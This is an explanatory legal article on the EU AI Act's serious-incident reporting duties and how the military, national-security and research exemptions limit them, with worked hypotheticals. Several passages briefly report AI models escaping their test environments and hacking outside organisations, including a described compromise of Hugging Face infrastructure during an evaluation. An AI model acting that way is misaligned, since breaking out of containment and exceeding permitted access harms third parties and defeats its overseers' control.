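# Research, Testing and Military Exemptions in the EU AI Act and Their Effect on Incident Reporting

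## The AI Act's reporting duties and when they begin

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets conditions for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices, and puts separate duties on the companies behind the most capable models. Two provisions require companies to report serious harm to public authorities, Article 73 for AI systems in the sensitive uses and Article 55(1)(c) for the most capable models. In July 2026 lawmakers amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved several dates and changed who supervises some systems.

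### A product-safety law

The Act takes its structure from EU product-safety law, which covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, most of a manufacturer's duties begin when the product reaches the market, and the rules largely leave earlier development to the manufacturer. The 2024 text, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) reproduces, also uses product-safety vocabulary throughout, including CE markings, conformity assessments, recalls and market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products, and now AI systems).

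When the reporting duties begin depends mainly on two events. A company *places on the market* an AI system or model when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. A company *puts into service* an AI system when it supplies the system to a user for first use, or starts using it itself in the EU, for the system's intended purpose. The second definition covers only systems, not models, and how far it applies to a company that uses its own model internally is disputed.

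A Californian developer that sells in the EU has the same duties under the Act as one in Paris. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people use their system's output there.

This scheme suits a product like a toaster better than it suits AI, because an AI model can harm outsiders while it is still being tested, whereas a toaster is unlikely to harm them while it is still being designed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face.

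### Systems, models and the companies responsible for them

An *AI system* is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a model, which generates the text, with an interface, filters, instructions and any tools the chatbot can use. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

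The top tier consists of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, informally called frontier models. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, says in its questions and answers on the Act that a provider can ask it to set the presumption aside for a model that is not among the most advanced. It says it can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

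A *high-risk AI system* is a different thing, and the name is a bit misleading. The label follows from the system's intended purpose, not from how capable it is. There are two ways to earn it:

- The system's purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. They include education, employment, credit scoring, law enforcement and the operation of critical infrastructure.
- The system is a safety component of a product under the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Medical software is the usual example.

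An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

A simple program that sorts CVs is high-risk, while a general chatbot built on a frontier model normally is not. Both labels can apply to one product, such as a recruitment tool built on a frontier model.

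Most duties fall on the *provider*. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. If a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A company that builds a system and runs it in its own offices can be both.

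### What counts as a serious incident

Both reporting duties use the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly causes at least one of four kinds of harm. The 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the fullest official interpretation of the four harms. The Commission published it in September 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 August. It is a draft and covers only high-risk systems, but the same definition applies to frontier models, so it is the natural place to start for them too.

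- **Point (a)** is "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health". The Commission's examples of serious harm include life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, serious psychological disease, and impairment of a body function, even a temporary one.
- **Point (b)** is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Both adjectives have to fit. A blackout that ends the same evening, with nothing destroyed, is probably not irreversible. A substation that takes years to replace would qualify, and so would the loss of patient records that nobody can reconstruct.
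- **Point (c)** is "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The word "serious" is missing here, so on a literal reading one small breach of data-protection law might count. The Commission reads the point narrowly and wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender.
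- **Point (d)** is "serious harm to property or the environment". For property, the Commission asks whether the owner can still use the thing for its intended purpose, and adds that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price.

The draft is not entirely consistent on point (c). The European Commission's example of indirect harm is a credit-scoring system that wrongly flags a person as unreliable, after which the lender refuses the loan. This involves one person and one loan, which is hard to reconcile with "on a large scale". Because the example is meant to illustrate causation, the large-scale test probably still applies, but a company deciding whether to report harm to a single person should know that the draft can be read either way.

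An incident counts as the cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. An AI system can also cause harm indirectly, for example when a doctor relies on its wrong analysis and treats a patient badly. The Commission would exclude harm caused by unexpected user errors or by use that is neither for the intended purpose nor reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Two features of the wording matter a lot for frontier models.

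Article 55 puts its reporting duty on providers of *models*, but the definition it relies on requires an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. This difference usually doesn't matter, because a model can hardly do anything in the world without some software around it. Whether the definition is met is more open to dispute when the model is still under development and the "system" is a test rig.

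The second is that the harm must have happened. The incident has to *lead to* one of the four harms, so a near miss is not a serious incident. If an AI system that controls part of a gas network opens the wrong valve and an engineer closes it before it causes harm, nobody has to report that under Article 73. According to the Commission's draft, the Act contains no duty to report plain "incidents". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose reporting framework the Commission wants to align with, has a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could have caused harm.

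Probability matters only for the causal link between the system and the harm. If the gas explodes, the provider must report once there is a reasonable likelihood that its system was responsible, even without proof. The provider has no duty to report when no harm has occurred.

Article 73 sets a short deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement". Under the Commission's draft, the infringement must also be a serious incident, which excludes near misses. Without that condition, the deadline could appear to cover them, because the definition of "widespread infringement" includes breaches that are merely likely to harm people in several countries.

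### Who reports, and to whom

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system on the EU market must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred, within two to fifteen days depending on the harm. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must report the incident first to the provider and then to the authorities.

The 2026 amendments changed who receives the reports in some cases. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose AI model, or on one from the same corporate group, its report now goes to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. Reports on systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines also go to the AI Office. National authorities still handle some systems built on a company's own model, including Annex I products, critical infrastructure and certain systems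 provided by police forces and banks.

For some high-risk systems, Article 73 requires providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights (point (c)). This limit applies to medical devices because medical-device law has its own reporting rules for injuries. It also applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The Commission's draft uses misread medical images to illustrate indirect harm, but software that reads such images will often be a medical device, in which case Article 73 would not require the provider to report the patient's injury.

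**Frontier models.** Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities (quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal). The article does not specify a number of days. That detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice for model providers.

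One event can trigger both duties. If a recruitment tool built on someone else's frontier model is found to reject women, the toolmaker has to consider its reporting duty under Article 73, and the model's provider has to consider its duty under Article 55.

### When the duties begin

The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the 2026 amendments. The row for older models comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

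| Date | What begins | What it means for incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models | Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties | The Commission can investigate and fine providers that fail to report |
| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition period for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 | Providers of these older models must comply as well |
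| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses | Providers of new recruitment, credit-scoring and similar systems must report |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products | Providers of new AI-based regulated products must report, within the limits above |

For the first year, frontier companies had a duty to report, but the Commission could not punish them for ignoring it. Since August 2026 the Commission can request information, demand access to a model for evaluation and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, as the European Commission explained in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The same page describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, so the Commission is unlikely to start with a fine.

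Article 73 binds no one until Article 6 applies, because it covers only providers of *high-risk* systems and Article 6 is the rule that makes a system high-risk. The amendments postponed Article 6 along with the rest of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, which is defensible if the article is read alone, since it is in a different chapter and was not itself postponed.

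Article 111(2) supports the same reading. Apart from the outright bans, the Act applies to high-risk systems that reach the market before the new start date only if their design changes significantly from that date. So the better view is that nobody has to file an Article 73 report until 2 December 2027.

According to the recitals to the amending regulation, once a single unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the cutoff date, the Article 111(2) exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment system that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes much could therefore stay exempt from the reporting duty permanently. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

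In December 2026, then, the only reporting duty in operation is the one on providers of models with systemic risk.

### Outside the Act, or inside it with no duty to report

A company can lawfully stay silent about an incident for two quite different reasons.

The activity may fall outside the Act. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems and models that exist solely for scientific research and development, and research, testing or development work before release. The amendments did not change these exclusions; Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the scientific research exclusion with its original wording. Where an exclusion holds, none of the Act's duties apply, and the AI Office cannot use its powers under the Act to ask about the activity. Other laws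 may still apply.

An activity may also fall under the Act without any duty to report, and this is the usual case. According to the European Commission, companies can develop and use most AI systems under existing law with no additional obligations. For example, the provider of a customer-service chatbot built on a small model must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, but neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires a report if the chatbot causes a serious injury. Machinery is another example, because the 2026 amendments moved it to a part of Annex I where Article 73 does not apply. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

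The Act also covers near misses with released frontier models. The provider need not file a serious-incident report, but it must still assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, and the AI Office can still ask questions. The Office seems to be doing so. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

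A provider may also become subject to reporting duties once the Commission designates its model as posing systemic risk or adds its system's use to Annex III. Exclusions depend on the facts of the activity and are worded strictly, with "exclusively" for military systems and "sole purpose" for scientific ones. A company that relies on an exclusion has to show that its facts fit those words, and the fact that nobody was hurt does not show this.

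Releasing an AI system or model as free and open-source does not remove either reporting duty, because the Act's open-source exclusion does not cover models or high-risk systems.

### The questions in order

The first question in deciding whether an incident must be reported is whether the AI Act covers the system, because even a death can go unreported if the system was purely military.

1. **Is the use military?** If people use the system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the Act does not apply and there is nothing to report under it.
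2. **Is it research or pre-release work?** Systems and models that exist only for scientific research are outside the Act. So is development and testing before release, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions.
3. **Has internal use begun?** A company that starts using its own system in the EU for its intended purpose may have put it into service, even with no outside customers. If so, it can no longer call the work pre-release.
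4. **Is it a real-world test?** Temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation has its own rules, and the pre-release exclusion does not cover it.
5. **Does a reporting duty apply?** At present it does only if the company is the provider of a model with systemic risk. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems join them.
6. **Is the harm serious enough?** Someone has to match what happened to one of the four points of Article 3(49), and find at least a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused it.

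## Military, defence and national security uses

Because of the military exclusion in Article 2(3), if an army's AI system picks out the wrong target and people die, nobody has to report the deaths under Article 73.

The military, defence and national security exclusion is wide, but it can stop applying quite easily, for instance if the army temporarily lends the system to the police. It also mentions only AI systems, not models, so it is unclear whether the provider of a frontier model has to report harm that a military customer causes with the model.

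### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) of the Act, which AGORA reproduces, excludes areas outside the scope of EU law. The Act also may not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security", even if a state entrusts national security tasks to a private company.

The main exclusion takes an AI system outside the Act "where and in so far" as its sale, first supply or use serves *exclusively* military, defence or national security purposes. This holds whether or not the system was modified beforehand.

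The words "in so far" apply the "exclusively" test to a particular sale or use rather than the whole product, so a single civilian customer does not bring a program under the Act for everyone. If an army uses an ordinary translation program to read intercepted messages, that use is outside the Act, while a travel agency's use of the same program is still covered.

Recital 24 supports this reading. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which explain the articles but do not bind anyone by themselves. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, a law firm's copy, deals with mixed uses as follows:

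- If a provider markets a system for civilian or police work and an army uses it for military purposes, the military use is outside the Act.
- If a provider markets a system for both military and civilian (or police) purposes, the system is "dual use". It falls under the Act, and the provider must make it comply. The army can still use it for military purposes as it sees fit.
- If someone uses a military system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act covers that use. Whoever uses it that way must make sure that it complies.

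A provider therefore has to ask what it is selling the system for, and a user has to ask what it is using the system for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) infers a system's intended purpose from its instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents taken together. Ruling out a use in the terms of service does not help if the rest of the material promotes it. The draft is about high-risk uses rather than military ones, but the same reasoning would make it harder for a defence company to claim the military exemption if its brochure promoted the system for police use.

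Whether the Act applies does not depend on who carries out the activity. A private company that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency is outside the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Equally, armed forces and defence ministries are not exempt simply because of their status.

In December 2025, for example, France's armed forces ministry signed a three-year framework agreement with the French AI company Mistral (Army Recognition, 2026). It covers the armed forces and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Both also do civilian work, such as researching nuclear power and making charts for merchant ships. If they use Mistral's software for that work, they cannot rely on the military exclusion, even though the ministry signed the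 contract.

The scope of the military exclusion remains partly unclear. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that an early draft did not make clear whether the exclusion covered systems that companies build on their own initiative to sell to armies, or whether peacekeeping counted as military. The final text resolves the first question by excluding systems marketed exclusively for military purposes, whoever makes them, but leaves the second open. Recital 24 lists "humanitarian" purposes among those the Act covers, so an army that uses its drone software to find flood victims is probably subject to the Act during the rescue.

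The Act normally applies to foreign companies whose output is used in the EU, but the last sentence of Article 2(3) exempts them if that output is used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, an American firm could analyse satellite images in Virginia and send its findings to the Polish army for military use without falling under the Act. The exemption would no longer apply if the firm also sent those findings to the Polish traffic police.

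### The legal reasons and the Court of Justice

Recital 24 bases the exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence uses, it adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. International law includes rules on whom soldiers may attack, but it has no equivalent of Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents to an authority by a deadline.

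A government cannot make something a matter of national security simply by calling it that. The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. The European Commission notes that the Court has refused to extend the term to road safety or the administration of justice. In *Privacy International* (2020), the Court also held that a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security.

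The exclusion is contentious where it covers private companies. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court considered French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep data about their customers for the authorities. It held that EU privacy rules applied because the laws imposed duties on private companies, and that only the state's own activities were exempt. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this ruling because it exempts private companies too. On this view, the Court's case law outranks the Act, and a future judgment could limit the exclusion to purely governmental activity.

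The argument has a weakness, because *La Quadrature du Net* interpreted one particular directive on telecoms privacy. The Court contrasted that directive with an older data-protection law, whose security exclusion applied regardless of who processed the data, and accepted that this broader wording could cover private companies. Article 2(3) of the AI Act has similarly broad wording, so a contractor working for an intelligence agency can probably rely on the exclusion, unless the Court decides that the treaties themselves limit such exclusions.

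Vogiatzoglou points out that EU data-protection law can still apply to the contractor's work if private companies collected the personal data, even when the AI Act excludes that work.

The boundary between national security and ordinary policing is harder to draw. The Court treats a threat to national security as more serious and specific than the general, permanent risk of crime and disorder, but a terrorist plot can be both a security matter and a criminal case. The Commission considers police work to be covered by the Act, including work to prevent threats to public security, and takes the same view of the EU agencies Europol and Frontex. A counter-terrorism unit that uses AI to identify a suspect for arrest should therefore assume that the Act applies, even if an intelligence agency could use the same software outside the Act's scope.

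### One system passed from army to police to stadium

Suppose a company sells software that searches recorded camera footage for a particular face. This is a high-risk use under Annex III. The company adapts the software for an army, the army lends it to the police, and the company later sells the army's version to a football stadium. At each stage, the software matches the wrong man, and the people relying on the match badly injure him while detaining him.

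The army uses the adapted version exclusively for military purposes, to look for enemy fighters, so an injury caused by a bug in it is not reportable, either now or after the high-risk rules start. The exclusion does not cover the company's commercial version. If the same bug injures a shopper through that version, the company has to treat the injury as an incident with a civilian system.

If an army lends its copy of an AI system to a police force for a weekend to find a robbery suspect, even that brief use brings the system under the Act. The Commission expects the police to check that the system complies before they use it.

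It is less clear who must file the report. Under Article 25(1), a user who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. This probably applies to the police here, although the article was plainly not written for borrowed military software. If the police are only deployers, they still have a deployer's duty to report, though they may leave out sensitive operational data. Either way, the police cannot rely on the army alone to report.

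The company now sells the army's version to a stadium that wants to spot banned fans. This is an ordinary civilian sale, so the software's military history does not exempt it from the Act. As the provider, the company must meet the high-risk requirements and report the injury to the market surveillance authority.

| Who uses it | Does the Act apply? | In December 2026 | After 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
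| Army | No | No report | No report |
| Police | Yes | No report yet, because Article 73 binds nobody | The police report, as provider or deployer |
| Stadium | Yes | No report yet, for the same reason | The company reports |

The last column shows the result if the transition rule for older systems does not apply. Under that rule, a stadium version sold before December 2027 could stay exempt. The police could perhaps argue that the army's copy is also an older system, but only until 2 August 2030.

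The problem is worse if the stadium buys a surplus copy from a dealer and changes the system's purpose itself, because the stadium then becomes the provider. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original provider to tell the new one about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A defence contractor can easily include that statement in the manual. Military secrecy may also cover earlier failures. The stadium could then install software that had already led soldiers to the wrong man, and nobody would be required to tell it about the error.

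### When an army uses a frontier model

The answers for December 2026 change if the software runs on a model with systemic risk, because the duty on model providers is already in force. The best-documented military use of such a model is the Pentagon's use of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic.

Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks in early 2026 when the Pentagon and Anthropic came into dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow its use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and set out to remove Claude within six months. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere, according to Constantin (2026) in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

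Constantin concludes that the parties to the same dispute in Europe would have no regulator to turn to, because the AI Act does not cover military uses at all. This is right about the systems that a military builds around a model, but probably too broad a claim about the model itself.

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", while the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". Lawmakers evidently could have excluded models from Article 2(3) too, but they did not, and they did not add the word when they reopened Article 2 in 2026.

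Anthropic sells Claude in the EU, so Article 55 requires it to report serious incidents if the model has systemic risk. This duty has no exception for military customers and no limit on where the harm happens. A serious incident has to involve an AI system, and a military system counts as one because the definition in Article 3(1) has no condition about purpose.

If Claude misread an intelligence report inside a military planning system and aircraft bombed a clinic as a result, the military would have no duty to report the incident under the EU AI Act. Read literally, the Act would still require Anthropic to report it.

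The argument concerns strikes that go wrong because of the AI, so accepting it would not mean a report to Brussels for every air strike. If a weapon kills the enemy soldier it was aimed at, there is no malfunction, and it would be hard to call the death an "incident".

There are several objections to the literal reading, and they are not equally good.

The military exclusion may omit the word "models" because it is older than the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. Governments and campaigners were already arguing over the exclusion in 2021 and 2022. The literal reading would also mean that if a company trained a large model solely for the French army, the Act would apply to the model but not to any system built on it. France is unlikely to have agreed to that. A court could avoid this result by treating purely military models as exempt too, but this would not clearly help Anthropic,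 because Claude is on general sale.

The national security reservation at the start of Article 2(3) is a better objection to reporting, because it limits the whole Act, including its rules on models. If a report from Mistral revealed how French intelligence uses the company's software, France could argue that the reporting duty interferes with its national security powers. The reservation protects only EU member states, so the Pentagon could not rely on it, and the legal case for reporting is stronger when the customer is American.

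Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, has the same limit. France took a step towards invoking it in June 2026, when its armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest" (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité*, 2026). But Article 346 gives this right to states, not companies, so Mistral could not use it to hide an embarrassing failure that France was willing to disclose. The Court also expects a state to show why secrecy is necessary in the particular case, so a general declaration about defence AI may not be enough.

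Secrecy need not rule out every report. Article 55 requires providers to report "relevant information", and the Act obliges the AI Office to keep it confidential. A provider could describe the fault in the model and leave out the target, the place and the unit, though a defence ministry might not agree to even that.

The strongest objection is the practical one that the provider may never find out about an incident. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic stated in an April 2026 court filing that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch", once the Pentagon deploys them. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it was answering the accusation that it might interfere with military operations. Newsday (2026) also reported the company's statement that it cannot manipulate Claude inside classified networks. Even allowing for the lawsuit, it is quite believable that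 a company cannot monitor a classified network from outside. Mistral may be in a similar position, because its models for the French forces run on France's own infrastructure, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026).

A company cannot report an incident it does not know about, but its ignorance does not create a legal exemption. Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, which seems to demand some effort, such as a contract term under which the customer passes on unclassified news of failures. Providers also sometimes learn of failures from a support request or a newspaper.

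Article 55 also applies only to models that the provider has placed on the EU market, so it does not cover a separate model used by the military but never sold there. A lightly adapted commercial model might not count as separate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that not every modification or fine-tuning creates a new model, although it mainly concerns companies that adapt someone else's model.

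On balance, the provider of a marketed frontier model should assume it must report a serious incident it knows about, even if the harm came through a military customer's exempt system. The case for reporting is good when the customer is a non-EU military using the commercial model, but much weaker when an EU government objects on security grounds. The Commission's 2025 guidelines discuss only systems, not models, which is unsurprising because they concern banned uses of AI. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the provider must report in these cases.

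### The argument over the exclusion

Governments defend the exclusion on grounds of sovereignty and urgency. The French ministry justified its June 2026 decision by citing the need to be ready for a possible high-intensity conflict by 2030. Military AI is also arguably still subject to other rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards, which are "de facto mandatory".

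This is a fair answer to the claim that nobody checks military AI, but a weaker one on incident reporting. A procurement standard may require a contractor to tell the defence ministry about a failure, but it does not get that information to a civilian regulator, who might be supervising a product with the same fault.

Critics worry most about systems that move from military to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking a system only when it reaches the civilian market is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the models. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that systems trained on military data may fail to meet civilian standards. The stadium example suggests their concern is justified, because the Act applies once the stadium starts using the software but does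 not require anyone to give the authorities a record of what went wrong when the army used it.

Rights groups also fear that governments will stretch "national security" to cover policing and border control. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus phone spyware scandal as a bad precedent for governments using national security to avoid EU oversight. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act covers police and Frontex, but the guidelines are not binding. The authority running an operation will usually be the first to decide whether it counts as national security, and if it wrongly decides that it does, it will not file an incident report that would reveal the mistake.

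*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) instead proposes a separate European framework for military AI, on the assumption that lawmakers are unlikely to bring military AI under the Act. That assumption seems realistic, given that they left Article 2(3) unchanged in 2026. The EU funds military AI through the European Defence Fund but has little oversight of the results. A Commission spokesperson told Besliu that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". No EU institution has the authority to track the AI systems the EU paid for after the projects end.

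## Research and testing before release

A developer with no military customers may still be outside the AI Act because it is doing scientific research or has not released anything yet. If an unreleased model causes a death during a laboratory test, the Act usually does not require the developer to report the death.

The AI Act has two separate exemptions for research and development. Under Article 2(6), a system or model built for scientific research can be exempt for its whole life. Article 2(8) covers almost any kind of development work, but only until the system or model is released or first used.

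### Two exemptions with different limits

Article 2(6), in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. If a university builds a system to study images of tumours and never uses it to treat anyone, the system can stay exempt for as long as it runs.

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The work can be entirely commercial, so a firm developing credit-scoring software can rely on the exemption until it supplies the first bank. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

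| | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) |
|---|---|---|
| What is exempt | A system or model, and its output | Work on a system or model |
| Product development | Not exempt | Exempt |
| When it ends | When someone uses the system for anything besides science | When someone places it on the market or puts it into service |
| Real-world testing | Not mentioned | Not exempt |

The exemption in Article 2(6) depends on both how a system was developed and how it is used. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university that buys a commercial system for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only for research. The system is not exempt, because its developer did not make it for scientific research.

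Meszaros and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which developers start building a melanoma detector for hospital patients, then change their minds and finish it purely as a research tool. Read literally, Article 2(6) does not cover the detector, but they think this would be illogical and call the case unclear. The developers can't be sure that Article 2(6) applies, but Article 2(8) still exempts their work until the detector is first used.

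Under Recital 25, which AI Act Explorer reproduces, the Act still applies in the more common case of an AI system that researchers merely happen to use. If a chemist asks a commercial chatbot to plan an experiment and the flask explodes, the chatbot's provider can't claim the research exemption.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European drug industry's trade body, EFPIA, cites both exemptions and recital 25 in support of its position on AI in the industry. The argument is strong for a model that a drug company builds solely to study proteins, but weak for the general chatbot its chemists use.

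Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so a system might be exempt when the model inside it is not, or the reverse. Suppose a university builds a laboratory assistant on a commercial frontier model, and the assistant injures a student. The assistant may be exempt as a scientific system, but the model is a commercial product, and its provider may still have to report the injury under Article 55.

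Article 3(63), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, excludes models used for research and prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. On a literal reading, an unreleased frontier model therefore falls outside the definition, and Article 55 does not apply to it. In a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying calls this a structural gap because the models that broke out of tests in 2026 had not yet been released.

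Recital 109 adds that people who "develop or use" models for scientific research need not comply with the duties of model providers. This wording is broader than Article 2(6), which requires a scientific purpose in both development and use. Pistillo cites several Court of Justice judgments under which a recital cannot override an article, so a company should not rely on recital 109 where the exemption in Article 2(6) does not apply.

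### What does Article 2(8) add?

Michèle Finck, a law professor at the University of Tübingen, has questioned what effect Article 2(8) has. Most duties begin only at market placement or putting into service, so a developer seems to have nothing to be exempt from before then. Yet courts generally assume that lawmakers meant each provision to have some effect.

Article 2(8) may have no effect of its own, and lawmakers may have included it as reassurance. Pistillo comes close to this view, treating the provision as consistent with the Act's general scope rather than as an exception to it. The Act's history makes this plausible, since critics had complained that early drafts contained no research exemptions.

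Another possibility is that Article 2(8) prevents other provisions of the Act from applying to early work. The Act covers deployers in the EU as well as providers, and a developer in Paris that runs its unfinished system every day is arguably deploying it. Article 52 also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, and the provider can learn this long before release. Without Article 2(8), a lawyer could argue that duties like these begin during development.

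The scope of the research exemptions also matters for the Act's bans, some of which cover the use of a system as well as its sale. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that even in-house research on a banned type of system could break the law. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which exempt research from the whole Regulation, including the bans.

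The important part of Article 2(8) may be its last sentence, on real-world testing. On this view, lawmakers stated the general rule mainly so that they could add an exception that brings some early work under the Act.

These explanations are compatible, but the most convincing seems to be that Article 2(8) is meant to stop the Act from applying by other routes, because every part of the provision then has an effect.

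Article 2(8) can be read in two ways, and the choice could decide whether a company has to report an old incident. Suppose a model kills someone during a laboratory test in May, and the company releases it in September. If Article 2(8) permanently removes the test from the Act, the test stays outside the Act after the release. If Article 2(8) merely restates when the duties start, the AI Office could argue that the company became a provider in September and must now document and report what it knows about the death. The Office could add that some duties of frontier providers cover a model's whole lifecycle, including development. The first reading better fits the words "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity", but no court has ruled on the question.

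The AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the questions to cases in which the companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations. Whether the Act covers models that escape from testing is an open question in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (5 December 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January.

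This doesn't show that the exemption fails. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU, so the Office can ask how they manage the risks of those models without deciding whether Article 2(8) exempts the unreleased ones.

### Science or product development?

Article 2(8) exempts both scientific and product-oriented work before release, so the distinction hardly matters at that stage. Once someone starts using the system, it can stay exempt only if it is purely scientific. A company that uses its own model internally for AI research, for example, may want to call that research scientific.

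The Act contrasts "scientific" with "product-oriented" research in recital 25 but defines neither. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, does define scientific research for its own purposes, and Pistillo uses that definition as a guide to the AI Act. Wyber (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* by writing that no EU instrument currently defines research in its operative provisions.

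REACH defines *scientific research and development* as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance per year. It defines *product and process orientated research and development* as scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance, which can include trials in a pilot plant or in full-scale production.

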